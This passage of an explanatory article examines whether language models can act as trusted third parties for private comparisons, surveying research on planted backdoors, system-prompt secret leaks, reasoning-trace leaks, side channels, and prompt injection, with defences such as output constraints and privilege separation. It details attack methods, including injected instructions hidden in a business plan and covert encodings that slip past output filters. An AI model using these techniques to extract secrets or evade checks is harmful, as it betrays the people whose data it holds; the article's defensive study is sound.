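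Bob also doesn't choose his input at random. If the model errs on one business plan in a million and Bob finds that plan, it will err every time he submits it. The test results apply only to the weights tested, so Alice and Bob also need attestation that the same weights ran.

A protocol's proof has neither of these limits. The argument for the comparison circuit has only two cases, equal bits and different bits, but it covers all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of 32-bit numbers, including any that Bob picks to cause trouble. The simulation proof also applies to every x and y. Faulty software can still undermine the guarantee, as it did in the cryptocurrency wallets.

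### Flaws that no efficient test can find

The model's maker could also plant an error on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a maker can plant one that no efficient test will find.

Their first construction works for any model that sorts inputs into categories, including a language model that may answer only "first" or "second". It uses a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key can sign messages and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures.

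1. The maker trains an honest model and generates the two keys.
2. The maker adds a component that looks for a validly signed message in the input.
3. If the component finds one, the model gives whatever answer the maker wants. Otherwise, it answers exactly as the honest model would.

Without the secret key, Alice could notice a difference only if one of her test inputs happened to contain a valid signature, and to find such an input she would have to forge one. Even seeing an input that Bob had used to trigger the backdoor wouldn't help her make another input that does.

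A 32-bit number is too short to contain a signature, which typically takes several hundred bits. The maker could instead choose one secret number that triggers the backdoor, but Alice could find it by trying all 4.3 billion possibilities. A business plan is long enough to contain a signature. If Bob can choose between two synonyms in 512 places, his choices can encode a 512-bit signature, and the plan will still read normally.

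This backdoor relies on a weaker assumption than the protocol the model would help to replace. The backdoor uses a signature scheme, and secure signature schemes exist if there are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Secure oblivious transfer, which Alice and Bob need in order to use a garbled circuit, requires such functions too. So if Alice and Bob can rely on a garbled circuit, a dishonest maker can rely on this backdoor.

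The theorem covers testing in which Alice only gives the model inputs and looks at its answers. If the weights are public, she can also inspect them and might find the added component. Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data, but it works only for certain simple models. These models apply randomly chosen transformations to the input and learn how to weight the results. The maker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random choices. One version relies on the difficulty of a problem related to lattices. Neither result shows that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a language model's published weights.

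In 2024, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended the idea to language models and to networks whose weights the tester can read, provided the maker first obfuscates the network, scrambling the program so that nobody can understand it. Companies don't ordinarily publish models in that form.

In the same year, Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues showed that a user can sometimes remove the effect of a backdoor without detecting it. Their methods require the right answers to follow a known kind of mathematical pattern. For example, if f is linear, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The user can pick r at random, run the model on x + r and on r instead of on x, and subtract the results. An attacker who chose x can't control either input.

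A similar trick works for the millionaires. If ordinary software adds the same large random number r to both fortunes, Bob can no longer choose the number that the model sees, and the answer stays the same because x > y exactly when x + r > y + r. But software that can add two numbers can also compare them, so the millionaires wouldn't need the model. For business plans, another model could reword both texts, which would probably destroy a signature hidden in Bob's choice of synonyms. The rewording might also remove the vague sentence about suppliers that made one plan look risky, and Alice and Bob would have to trust the second model as well.

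## Do models keep a secret they have been told to keep?

To keep their data private, Alice and Bob can instruct the model in its prompt to reveal only the answer. But the instruction is only more text in the same context window as the data. Training makes a model likely to follow it, but doesn't stop the data from influencing what the model writes.

Researchers have measured how well instructions to keep a secret work, mostly in tests where the model can write free-form text. Restricting the output to "first" or "second" would block most of the leaks they found. The instruction matters more when Alice and Bob want a longer answer, such as an explanation of why one business plan is riskier.

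### What happens when somebody asks?

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested twelve openly available models from six families. Each model's system prompt, the text that an operator puts at the start of the context window, described a service such as a hospital's patient portal and contained one invented record each for the logged-in user, a target and a bystander. A record included a birth date, a social security number and a diagnosis. The prompt also told the model that it could give users their own personal data but must never pass on anyone else's, "not even partially, translated, summarised or in another format".

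The user then sent a request of one or two sentences in everyday language. The 90 scenarios combined five services, three languages for the rule and six for the request. A program searched the replies for protected details. Most models refused when the user simply asked for the target's social security number and diagnosis, but many disclosed protected details when the user stated a wrong value and asked for a correction.

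| Model | Leaks when asked directly | Leaks when asked to correct a wrong value | The same, with a stricter rule | "Was T born before me?" answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 26% | 96% | 93% | 71% |
| Apertus 70B | 4% | 95% | 88% | 64% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4% | 87% | 78% | 64% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 66% | 21% | 59% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 60% | 76% | 70% | 59% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 27% | 15% | 65% |
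| EuroLLM 9B | 23% | 70% | 69% | 59% |
| EuroLLM 22B | 8% | 62% | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 27% | 13% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 1% | 81% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 1% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

When Apertus, a Swiss model, leaked a record in response to a correction request, it usually told the user that the value was wrong and supplied the right one. Some of its replies said that it could not confirm or correct the number, then gave the number. The stricter rule, which explicitly forbade confirming or correcting details about other people, cut Qwen3 32B's leaks by two thirds but barely affected Apertus 8B's.

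The last column covers a real private comparison, in which the model had both birth dates and the user asked whether the target, T, was born earlier. The rule forbade the model to reveal this one-bit answer, but Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B usually answered anyway, and 96% and 81% of their yes-or-no answers, respectively, were correct. Always saying "no" would have been correct in about 59% of the scenarios, and most of the other models did little or no better. Gemma and Llama were the most accurate at the forbidden comparison, and they were also among the three models that leaked least when asked for corrections. A filter that searches replies for names and numbers would not detect a one-word answer.

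Each user in the test had a fixed birth date, and Otroshi Shahreza did not try the halving method described earlier. If a model answered for any date the user chose, that method would find the target's exact birth date in at most 15 questions, since the invented people were all born between 1952 and 2003.

The operator's rule was the only protection in these tests, and the records were artificial. The percentages can therefore be used to compare models in the same situations, but not to estimate how often real services leak.

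### Can a model tell who may know what?

Besides keeping the secret, a trusted third party must give the answer to the people entitled to it. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tests both duties with a benchmark called PasswordEval. In each of its 500 scenarios, the model has a password and confidential information, and it should reveal the information only to users who give the password.

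The seven closed models from OpenAI and Google withheld the information from users without the password in at least 99.8% of cases. But they also refused many users who gave the correct password. GPT-4o gave the information to 83% of these users, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it to 95%.

The researchers then added a standard adversarial text to the requests. GPT-4o still gave nothing to users without the password, but it gave the information to only 38% of those with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash still gave the information to 96% of authorised users, but withheld it from only 40% of the others. A few lines of code can check a password without either error, and Sam and colleagues recommend doing such checks outside the model.

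These models are now old, and at least one newer model handles a similar task much better. Otroshi Shahreza added an exception to the confidentiality rule that let a registered representative receive another person's data. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B gave data to every registered representative in the test and to nobody else. It refused people who claimed to be a representative while logged in under another name, whereas Qwen3 8B gave data to 91% of these impostors.

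The task becomes harder when several people will read the answer. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) used 562 generated workplace group chats in which a model spoke on behalf of one employee. The model had notes about that person's preferences and private matters, such as an illness or immigration status. At the end of each chat, a colleague asked a legitimate work question that an assistant could answer without mentioning the private matter. Another model judged whether the reply revealed it.

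With no specific privacy instruction, GPT-5.5 revealed private information in 49% of the chats and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39%. In a separate comparison, the researchers told the models who must not learn the information. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14% of cases when only one person would read the reply and in 27% when the whole group would. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked it in 10% and 23%. Most of the smaller models also leaked more when the whole group would read the reply.

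Stronger instructions reduced leaks but made the models less useful. The strictest instruction cut GPT-5.5's leaks from 49% to 9% of chats, but the share of replies that used the employee's preferences fell from 82% to 66%. When a procedure made the model reason about privacy in explicit steps, 13% of replies leaked and 72% were useful. The strictest instruction reduced Llama 3 8B's leaks only from 58% to 54%.

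The researchers also asked the models who was in the chat, who already knew the information and who should be allowed to know it. The smaller Llama models often got the first question wrong. Frontier models often answered all three correctly and still leaked the information, so a model that can state the privacy rule won't necessarily follow it.

A language model wrote all the chats in English, so real groups may differ. But if three companies asked a model to compare their bids and explain the result to everyone, it would have to judge each detail with every recipient in mind.

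### Reasoning puts the data into words

Models compare numbers better when they reason before answering, but the text of that reasoning, called the trace, often contains the private data.

Otroshi Shahreza found reasoning traces that contained protected details when the final answer did not. This happened in 3% of Gemma 4 31B's replies to requests for data and 49% of Olmo 3.1 32B's. For questions with one-word answers, such as whether the target was born earlier, the rate ranged from 36% to 87%, depending on the model. A model that compares two dates step by step will usually write them down. Telling the models not to repeat personal data while reasoning did not significantly reduce leaks in any of them.

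A reasoning trace can make a model look more private than it is if only the final answers are checked. With reasoning switched on, the share of Qwen3 8B's final answers that leaked something fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies leaked something in either the answer or the trace. Models can also reveal data that nobody asked about. When asked about a form's deadline, Olmo 3 7B restated other people's records in 32% of its replies.

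Earlier researchers had seen the same problem. Sam and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never gave away a password in its answers, but often included it in the summaries of its reasoning that Google makes available. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Green and colleagues, who found that reasoning models leaked sensitive details more often in their traces than in their answers. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites evidence that longer reasoning can increase the leakage.

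If Alice and Bob want the accuracy of reasoning, they have to keep the reasoning trace inside the environment and erase it afterwards. They should also ask only one question per run, because some systems leave earlier reasoning in the context window for the next question. When Otroshi Shahreza asked a follow-up question in such a system, in 8 of 57 conversations Olmo 3 7B repeated part of a record it had withheld.

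Reasoning also affected whether models performed forbidden calculations. Otroshi Shahreza asked for facts derived from a record, such as the age difference between the user and the target, then changed one field in the record and asked again. A model that guessed would rarely be right both times. Apertus 8B was right both times in 26% of pairs without reasoning and 91% with it. Gemma 4 31B fell from 23% to 2% because it refused almost every such question when it used reasoning.

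### A refusal can give the answer away

One of these questions was whether the target had a mental-health diagnosis. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. For most people without a diagnosis, it simply answered "no". The model evidently looked up the diagnosis before deciding whether the question was too sensitive to answer.

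A user can learn a lot from this pattern. If half of all the people in question have such a diagnosis, a refusal raises the probability that the target is one of them from 50% to

0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 75%.

If only 10% have one, a refusal raises the probability to 25%. The reply itself contains nothing that a filter could remove.

To avoid leaking the diagnosis through its refusals, a model would have to refuse equally often whatever the record contains. Gemma 4 31B did so by refusing every time. The cryptographic definition of privacy rules out this leak, because a simulator that has never seen the diagnosis couldn't produce refusals that depend on it. The same problem would arise if a model declined to compare two business plans because one mentioned a criminal investigation.

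### Secrets in ordinary outputs

A model can also leak a secret while answering an unrelated question. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave each of eight proprietary models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI a secret number and told it never to reveal or hint at it. The models refused all 160 direct requests, but each model received only 20, so by the method used in the previous section, any one of them could still have a leak rate of up to 14%.

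The researchers then asked for harmless things, such as a list of random numbers, and tried to work out the secret from the replies. They did this in three steps:

1. They gave the public version of a model many secrets of their own choosing and collected its replies.
2. They trained a decoder, a much smaller language model, to predict the secret from the replies.
3. They tested the decoder on replies that the model had written while holding other randomly chosen secrets.

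The decoders recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, they recovered 82% of the secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, although a guess would succeed once in 10,000 times. To reach 82%, the researchers used each digit they had recovered to choose the next request. With eight digits, they got 41% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's individual digits right, compared with 10% by guessing. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast revealed nothing measurable about secrets of four or more digits.

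Training the decoder is a one-time expense. At list prices, collecting the replies from Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $134 for two-digit secrets and $5,000 for four-digit ones, and the same decoder would work on anyone who used that model.

These are best-case figures for an attacker, since the researchers reported the most successful combination of request and decoder for each model. The method also needs several conditions:

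- The attacker must know how many digits the secret has.
- The instruction must name a particular value to protect, because a general request to be discreet produced nothing for the decoder to read.
- The request must suit the purpose. Lists of numbers with the same length as the secret worked best, and in the two-digit tests, open-ended writing and conversation revealed nothing detectable.

Alice's fortune would meet the first two conditions if the parties had agreed on a format and told the model to protect her number. The attack also tends to find the most important digits first. With eight-digit secrets, it always recovered the first digit from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the first digit of a fortune matters more than all the others combined.

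The researchers also tested information that is less like a password. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 facts about an invented person, asked it to write routine texts such as emails, and trained a classifier to tell from the texts which facts had been in the context window. The classifier flagged a fact 32 percentage points more often when it had been in the context window than when it hadn't. The difference was 6 points for a language model that looked only for explicit mentions. The experiment used only one invented person, but it suggests that a written explanation of a comparison could reveal facts it never mentions.

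Fairoze and colleagues showed as well that a user who deliberately plants instructions can extract much longer secrets from some models.

### How avoiding a number reveals it

Fairoze and colleagues attribute much of this leakage to suppression, a model's tendency to avoid a value it must protect. Suppose a model's secret is 47 and somebody asks it for 1,000 random numbers from 00 to 99. A fair random source would produce 47 about ten times and would omit it from only about one in 23,000 such lists, so its absence from the model's list would be conspicuous.

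The researchers measure suppression for an N-digit secret as

1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ,

where P(secret) is how often the secret appears among the N-digit numbers the model writes. The result is 1 if the model never writes the secret and 0 if the secret appears as often as chance would predict. Real models prefer some numbers even when they have nothing to hide, so the decoder has to learn the habits of each model.

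In one test of this explanation, the context window also contained other numbers of the same length that the model had not been told to protect. The decoder found only the protected number. Models that suppressed more also generally leaked more, but this pattern came mainly from the difference between the leaky models and the resistant ones. GPT-5.4 suppressed slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 but leaked less.

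The wording of the instruction also mattered. The researchers trained decoders on replies to one standard instruction and then tried them on others.

| Model | Digits recovered under a long, formal policy | Under the standard instruction | Under "Keep it private" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% |

Guessing would recover the secret 10% of the time. The low figures on the right may be partly because the decoder was trained on different wording. But that can't explain why the first two models leaked more under the formal policy, which demanded secrecy more forcefully, than under the instruction used to train the decoder. The test used only ten secrets, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

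Models must reveal the secret in ways other than by avoiding the number. In another experiment, the researchers used real people's requests and deleted every digit from the replies. A decoder given only the remaining text still identified Claude Opus 4.6's one-digit secret in 61% of cases. The length of GPT-5.4's replies also depended on the secret, and a decoder given only that length identified it in 41% of cases.

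### An observer who has the weights

An attacker who has a copy of the model doesn't need to train a decoder. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, gave Qwen3-8B a four-digit PIN, told it not to reveal the PIN and asked for lists of ten random even numbers. For a candidate PIN s, they put s into their own copy of the prompt and calculated how likely the model would have been to write the lists they had seen:

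score(s) = Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) log P(listᵢ | s),

where Tᵢ is the number of tokens in list i. The candidate with the highest score was their guess. A model that kept the secret perfectly would give every candidate the same score.

From about 20 lists, the researchers identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, and 36 were among their top five guesses out of 10,000 possibilities. They had first discarded every list that contained the PIN or anything close to it. The method worked less well on two other small models, finding one of six PINs on one and none of six on the other. When they asked for numbers from 1 to 10, Qwen3-8B wrote nearly the same list whatever the PIN was, so the list no longer revealed it.

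These results are more relevant to Alice and Bob than one might expect from such small models. If they choose an openly available model so that they can attest it, Bob has the weights. He also knows the prompt and his own input.

Stricter wording had the opposite effect here from the one it had on Claude Opus 4.6. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested whether they could use a single list to identify the right prompt among five, four with different PINs and one with none. They succeeded 79% of the time with the ordinary secrecy instruction and 44% when the prompt warned the model of an audit for leaks, compared with 20% for guessing. The two studies used different models and warnings, so neither result supports a general rule about how to word the instruction.

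### What the differences between models mean

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) is the broadest survey. It covers the 363 text models listed in early October 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies. Each model received a random 16-character code and strict instructions to protect it. An AI agent, supervised by a researcher, then tried to talk the model into revealing the code. The agent succeeded with 296 models, 50 revealed nothing, and the other 17 were unusable.

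A success shows only that a model revealed the code at least once, because the agent then moved on to other models. Serpa and colleagues point out that the other 50 models are not necessarily secure, since an approach that nobody tried might have worked. The code also had no meaning, and a model might be less likely to reveal a credit card number.

None of the studies that measured how often models leak included a closed model newer than GPT-5.5, so the strongest models of December 2026 could leak at quite different rates, and not necessarily lower ones. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that more capable models leak more through their ordinary outputs, but their evidence is a correlation across eight models that loses statistical significance if either of two particular models is left out.

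How often a model leaks data can also change as its developers train it. When Otroshi Shahreza tested successive versions of Apertus 8B, the share of correction requests that led to a leak rose from 71% after the first stage of fine-tuning to 97% two stages later. The language of the rule can matter too. Llama 3.1 8B leaked data in response to 1% of correction requests when the rule was in French and about 40% when it was in German or Italian.

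Results like these describe how one version of a model tends to behave with a particular instruction and kind of request. They don't establish that telling a model to keep a secret is safe, or that every model will fail to keep one. A simulation proof applies to any program that carries out the protocol correctly, so Alice and Bob can replace their software without a new proof. But if they replace the model or reword the prompt, they have to test again whether the model keeps the secret.

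Gemma 4 31B leaked nothing in 270 correction requests, which puts its leak rate for such requests below about 1.1%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to correction requests. Under the same rule, the same model told users whether somebody else was older than they were.

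## What can a dishonest party extract from the model, and what do output limits stop?

An instruction to keep a secret protects Alice only as far as the model follows it. An output constraint restricts the output to an agreed list of answers, and separate software enforces it whatever the model does. This limits how much one run can reveal, and the proof is short. But a dishonest party may still be able to choose which fact leaks.

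### A limit that holds for any model

Suppose the system can release m different answers. Let p(x) be the probability that Bob gives to each possible version x of Alice's data before the run, and let p(a | x) be the probability that he sees answer a if her data are x. Before the run, his best guess at her data is right with probability maxₓ p(x). Afterwards, he guesses whichever x is most likely given the answer, and his overall chance of being right is

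Σₐ maxₓ p(x) · p(a | x) ≤ Σₐ maxₓ p(x) = m · maxₓ p(x).

The inequality holds because p(a | x) is never more than 1, and the last step holds because the sum has m equal terms. One run therefore multiplies Bob's chance of guessing right by at most m, so it reveals at most log₂ m bits. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it also covers a model that ignores its instructions, has a backdoor or runs on weights that Bob chose.

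With two possible answers, Bob's chance of guessing correctly can at most double. If he is trying to guess a random 32-bit number, it goes from 1 in 4.3 billion to 1 in 2.1 billion, which hardly matters. But if he wants to know whether Alice's company is under criminal investigation and thinks the odds are even, doubling his 50% chance makes him certain.

The same limit applies to ordinary programs. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves a version for the average number of bits that a program's output reveals about its secret input. The actual average can be far below the limit. A password check has two possible answers, but *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) calculates that one guess at a random 64-bit password reveals only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because the answer is almost always "wrong".

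Average leakage can also be misleading. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, repeats an example in which a system reveals the whole secret one time in eight. On average, seven eighths of the uncertainty about the secret remains, but the system is still too insecure for a cryptographic key. The chance of a correct guess is a better measure for Alice, who may make only one comparison.

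Mestel extends the limit to systems in which both parties choose an input. If the system is deterministic, the limit depends only on how many different answers Bob can see with the input that allows the most. The limit holds whichever fact Bob wants to guess, even one that is only correlated with Alice's data. Over k runs, it grows to k · log₂ m bits. The halving strategy described earlier reaches this limit, extracting a 32-bit number in 32 runs.

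### What counts as an answer?

For this limit, m is the number of results Bob can tell apart, which may be larger than the number of words on the agreed list.

| What Bob can observe | Distinguishable results | Most that one run can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "First" or "second" | 2 | 1 bit |
| The same, or a refusal | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| The same, or an error message | 4 | 2 bits |
| All four, and a response time of 1 to 60 whole seconds | 240 | 7.9 bits |
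| An explanation of 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000¹⁰⁰ | about 1,660 bits |

A party can also learn something when the model sends no message. In one of Shumailov and colleagues' examples, a model checks a company's systems for a regulator and notifies both of them only if it finds that the company handles private data insecurely. If no message comes, the regulator learns that the model found no such problem.

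The age-range example shows how easily a designer can allow an output that carries more information than the answer needs. The answer is a count from 0 to 5, but the suggested output is a floating-point number. A standard 32-bit one can carry up to 32 bits, more than enough for a company's whole list of age ranges, which takes only five. Restricting the output to whole numbers from 0 to 5 would reduce the limit to 2.6 bits.

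Bob may be able to cause an error on purpose by making his business plan so long that the two plans fit in the context window only if Alice's is shorter than a certain length. If he then gets an error message, he learns something about the length of her plan. The outer software can prevent this by replacing every refusal and error with one of the two permitted words, perhaps chosen at random. The output then stays limited to one bit, but some answers will be meaningless, and neither party will know which.

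Response time is harder to control, because a model writes one token at a time and longer replies take longer. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports an experiment in which a program with no special privileges ran on a different graphics processor in the same server as a language model. By timing its own work, and without sending the model anything, the program inferred the length of the model's replies and whether the model had refused a request. The experiment used models that kept part of their data in the server's main memory, which both processors shared.

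Duddu and He remove most of this signal by making the model produce the same number of tokens every time. The model writes its answer and then adds padding, which the system removes before releasing the answer. A model that reasons before it answers would need a fixed token count large enough for its longest reasoning, so every run would take as long as the slowest.

Even when the number of tokens is fixed, the time taken to generate them can vary with the text. Many systems use speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. The number accepted depends on the text. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), observers have used the resulting packet sizes and pauses to identify users' queries with over 90% accuracy. Alice and Bob should therefore switch this feature off or have the system send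 the whole answer in one packet.

Another approach is to control when the answer is released. *Mirage* (2026) deals with a different leak, in which a model responds faster to text it has recently processed for somebody else. It delays fast responses so that they look like slow ones, which works because a remote user sees only the delay. The two millionaires, Alice and Bob, could have the outer software release every answer exactly 30 seconds after the start, using a random word if the model hasn't finished. This would hide the timing from them, but not from somebody with a program on the same machine. The two answers should also have the same length, because encryption doesn't ordinarily hide the length of a message and an eavesdropper could tell "first" (five letters) from "second" (six).

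### One bit about what?

Suppose Alice and Bob ask a model which of their business plans is riskier, with Alice's plan first. Bob would rather know whether Alice depends on a single supplier, because he could buy that supplier. He adds a sentence to his own plan telling the model to answer "first" if the other plan relies on one supplier and "second" if it doesn't. This is a prompt injection, text in an input that a model treats as an instruction although the input was meant only as data.

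| Alice's plan | Answer to the agreed question | Answer if the model obeys Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier than Bob's, one supplier | First | First |
| Riskier than Bob's, several suppliers | First | Second |
| Safer than Bob's, one supplier | Second | First |
| Safer than Bob's, several suppliers | Second | Second |

Both columns contain only permitted words and reveal at most one bit, so the output constraint has worked as intended. But suppose Bob initially thinks Alice is equally likely to have one supplier or several, and that her plan has a 60% chance of being riskier than his if she has one and a 40% chance if she has several. An honest "first" raises his estimate that she has one supplier from 50% to 60%. If the model always obeys his sentence, "first" raises it to 100%. If the model obeys only nine times in ten and otherwise answers honestly, "first" raises it to 96%.

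Alice receives the same word and takes it for the result of the comparison. She can't check Bob's plan for such an instruction, because he is entitled to keep the plan secret. Only something inside the environment can check it, and anything that could recognise every possible instruction in ordinary language would have to be a model itself.

A garbled circuit for x > y gives Bob much less choice of question than a model that follows instructions in the text. With the circuit, he can only ask whether Alice's 32-bit number is greater than a y he chooses. That gives him 2³² of the 2^(2³²) possible yes-or-no questions about a 32-bit number, and he can't ask whether it is odd, for example. With the model, he can ask almost any question about Alice's plan that the model can answer, and he can ask a new one each time if he can repeat the run.

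The cryptographic definition protects Alice only if the agreed function is narrow enough. The function is fixed here too if it is defined as whatever this model answers when it reads the two texts. Bob's sentence is then only an unusual input, and a perfect trusted third party who ran the model would give him the same answer. This is formally correct, but it makes the guarantee nearly worthless. Alice and Bob could equally use a two-party protocol to run any program that Bob supplies on Alice's data. The protocol would reveal nothing beyond the output, but Bob would decide what the output was.

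### How often do models obey injected text?

*The Ranking Blind Spot* (2025) tested models that judge which of two passages is more relevant to a search query. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*. In 4,096 cases for each model, they let the model choose between two passages, added an instruction to the losing passage and asked again. One instruction told the model to choose the marked passage, and the other redefined relevance so that the marked passage would qualify.

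| Model | Switched when told which to choose | Switched when given a new definition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.1% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.0% | 100% |
| Flan-T5 XL (3B) | 4.4% | 3.0% |

Larger models were generally more vulnerable, with many exceptions. Flan-T5, an older Google model, resisted both attacks. It has a separate component that processes the whole input before the model generates any output, and Yin and colleagues suggest that this helps. Without an attack, Flan-T5 ranked search results almost as well as Qwen3 8B, so its resistance isn't simply a failure to understand the task. But it couldn't produce a valid ranking of a whole list, so it may not be capable enough to judge business plans.

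The wording of the agreed question also affects how often an attack succeeds. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), the same attack on Mistral-7B succeeded 37.5% of the time with a plain prompt and 96.25% of the time with a widely used alternative.

Attackers can also search for text that works. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) describes an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly altered and reworded its attacks and succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against Gemma 3 4B. Open models were more vulnerable than closed ones, and attacks developed on one open model worked on another up to 62.6% of the time. A survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), cites earlier attacks of this kind with success rates of 89% to 99%. Maloyan's best defence, a vote among seven different models, reduced the rate for Gemma from 73.8% to 19.3%, but Alice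 and Bob would have to pay for all seven models.

The models named in these studies are small or fairly old, so the strongest models of late 2026 may resist these attacks better. The passages in the ranking tests were short, about 56 words on average in the main collection, and the attacks worked less well on longer passages. A business plan is much longer, but Bob can repeat his instruction as often as he likes.

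A more important difference is that these attackers only wanted their own text to win. Bob asks the model to look up a detail in Alice's plan and answer accordingly. Fairoze and colleagues tested something closer to Bob's attack. They gave an AI assistant a file containing an invented social security number, among up to 256,000 tokens of other material. Another model, trained by reinforcement learning, then wrote a message that induced the assistant to use as many exclamation marks as the number's first digit. A second message contained a request for the remaining digits in the same form.

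The method extracted all nine digits from Claude Opus 4.6 in 52 of 70 trials and from Gemini 3.1 Pro in 29 of 70. Neither model ever disclosed the number when asked for it directly. Claude usually wrote out the number before encoding it, which a filter for digits would catch, but Gemini never did.

Limiting the assistant's output to "first" or "second" would have been effective here. A nine-digit number contains about 30 bits, so an attacker would need at least 30 runs to be sure of getting all of it. The limit protects long secrets well but does little to protect single facts, such as whether Alice has one supplier.

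### Inputs with no room for instructions

Alice and Bob can prevent prompt injection by keeping free text away from the model that compares their inputs. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes using one model to read untrusted text and another to take actions, and passing only certain types of data, such as integers and yes-or-no values, from the first to the second. An integer can't express an instruction, so sending one can't inject a prompt into the second model. The same is true in the model-based version of the millionaires' problem.

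A long list of integers is less safe than a single integer. For the age-range comparison, Shumailov and colleagues suggest a list of ages as the input. In ASCII, the numbers 65 to 90 represent capital letters, so a list of elderly customers' ages could spell out an instruction. The model would have to decode the instruction and follow it, but Maloyan lists character codes among the methods that got past layered defences in a 2024 competition. Counting the customers in each age range before the data reaches the model would remove the order of the list, which the instruction depends on.

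The difficulty is that numbers are also the inputs that a garbled circuit compares cheaply, with a proof that covers everything Bob might enter.

Alice and Bob could apply the same split to the business plans by having the model score each one from 0 to 100 in a separate run. This would also remove the bias towards one position. Bob's hidden sentence could still improve his own score, as could lying about his finances. But it couldn't extract anything about Alice's suppliers, because her plan wouldn't be in the context window when the model read his. The last step would then be the millionaires' problem with seven-bit numbers, which takes seven AND gates.

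Some questions can't be split this way. Shumailov and colleagues describe research groups that want to know whether they are working on the same problem. The model has to compare the ideas themselves, so scoring each group's list of projects separately wouldn't help. A model is most useful for questions like this, but to answer them it has to read Bob's text next to Alice's.

If Bob suspects that Alice's group is working on a particular idea, he can check without an injection by listing the idea as his own project and seeing whether the answer is yes. No protocol can prevent this kind of false input either, but free text lets him test any idea he can describe.

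### Duddu and He's defences for free text

Some answers can't be reduced to a short list. Duddu and He built their system, a trusted model environment, for tasks in which the model returns free text, and they tested three:

- **Questions about a document.** One party supplies a document and the others ask questions about it. The test used 250 passages with five questions each.
- **Shared categories.** Each party supplies a set of short texts, and the model names the categories that occur in every set. The texts were 250 Wikipedia abstracts in 14 categories.
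- **Questions to a database.** One party supplies many records and the others ask questions that the model answers from them. The test used 1,000 passages and 250 questions.

In the third task, the model reads every record in a fixed order so that the machine's operator can't tell which ones were relevant. This added an overhead of 233% with 10 records and 2,567% with 80.

The researchers used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (weights) and protected the models' inputs in three steps. First, they retrained each model to make it less likely to disclose protected items. Second, a monitor model checked every answer for protected items or indirect descriptions of them. Third, if the monitor found any, a paraphraser model rewrote the answer without them. Otherwise, the answer went out unchanged. The monitor and the paraphraser were both copies of Qwen3-8B. If the system couldn't read the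 monitor's verdict, it treated the answer as a leak.

The first step uses latent adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training shows a model hostile prompts and teaches it not to comply. Here, the training program instead changes the model's internal activity directly, looking for the small change that makes a disclosure most likely, and then adjusts the model to withhold the secret even so. In simplified form, the training minimises the average of

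max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [−log(1 − P(secret | x, q, h + δ))] + β · D,

where x is the private document, q is the question, h is the model's internal activity and δ is the change, whose size may not exceed ε. P is the probability that the answer discloses a protected item, and the first term grows without limit as P approaches 1. D measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model, and β sets how heavily this counts. Without D, the model could satisfy the first term by never saying anything useful.

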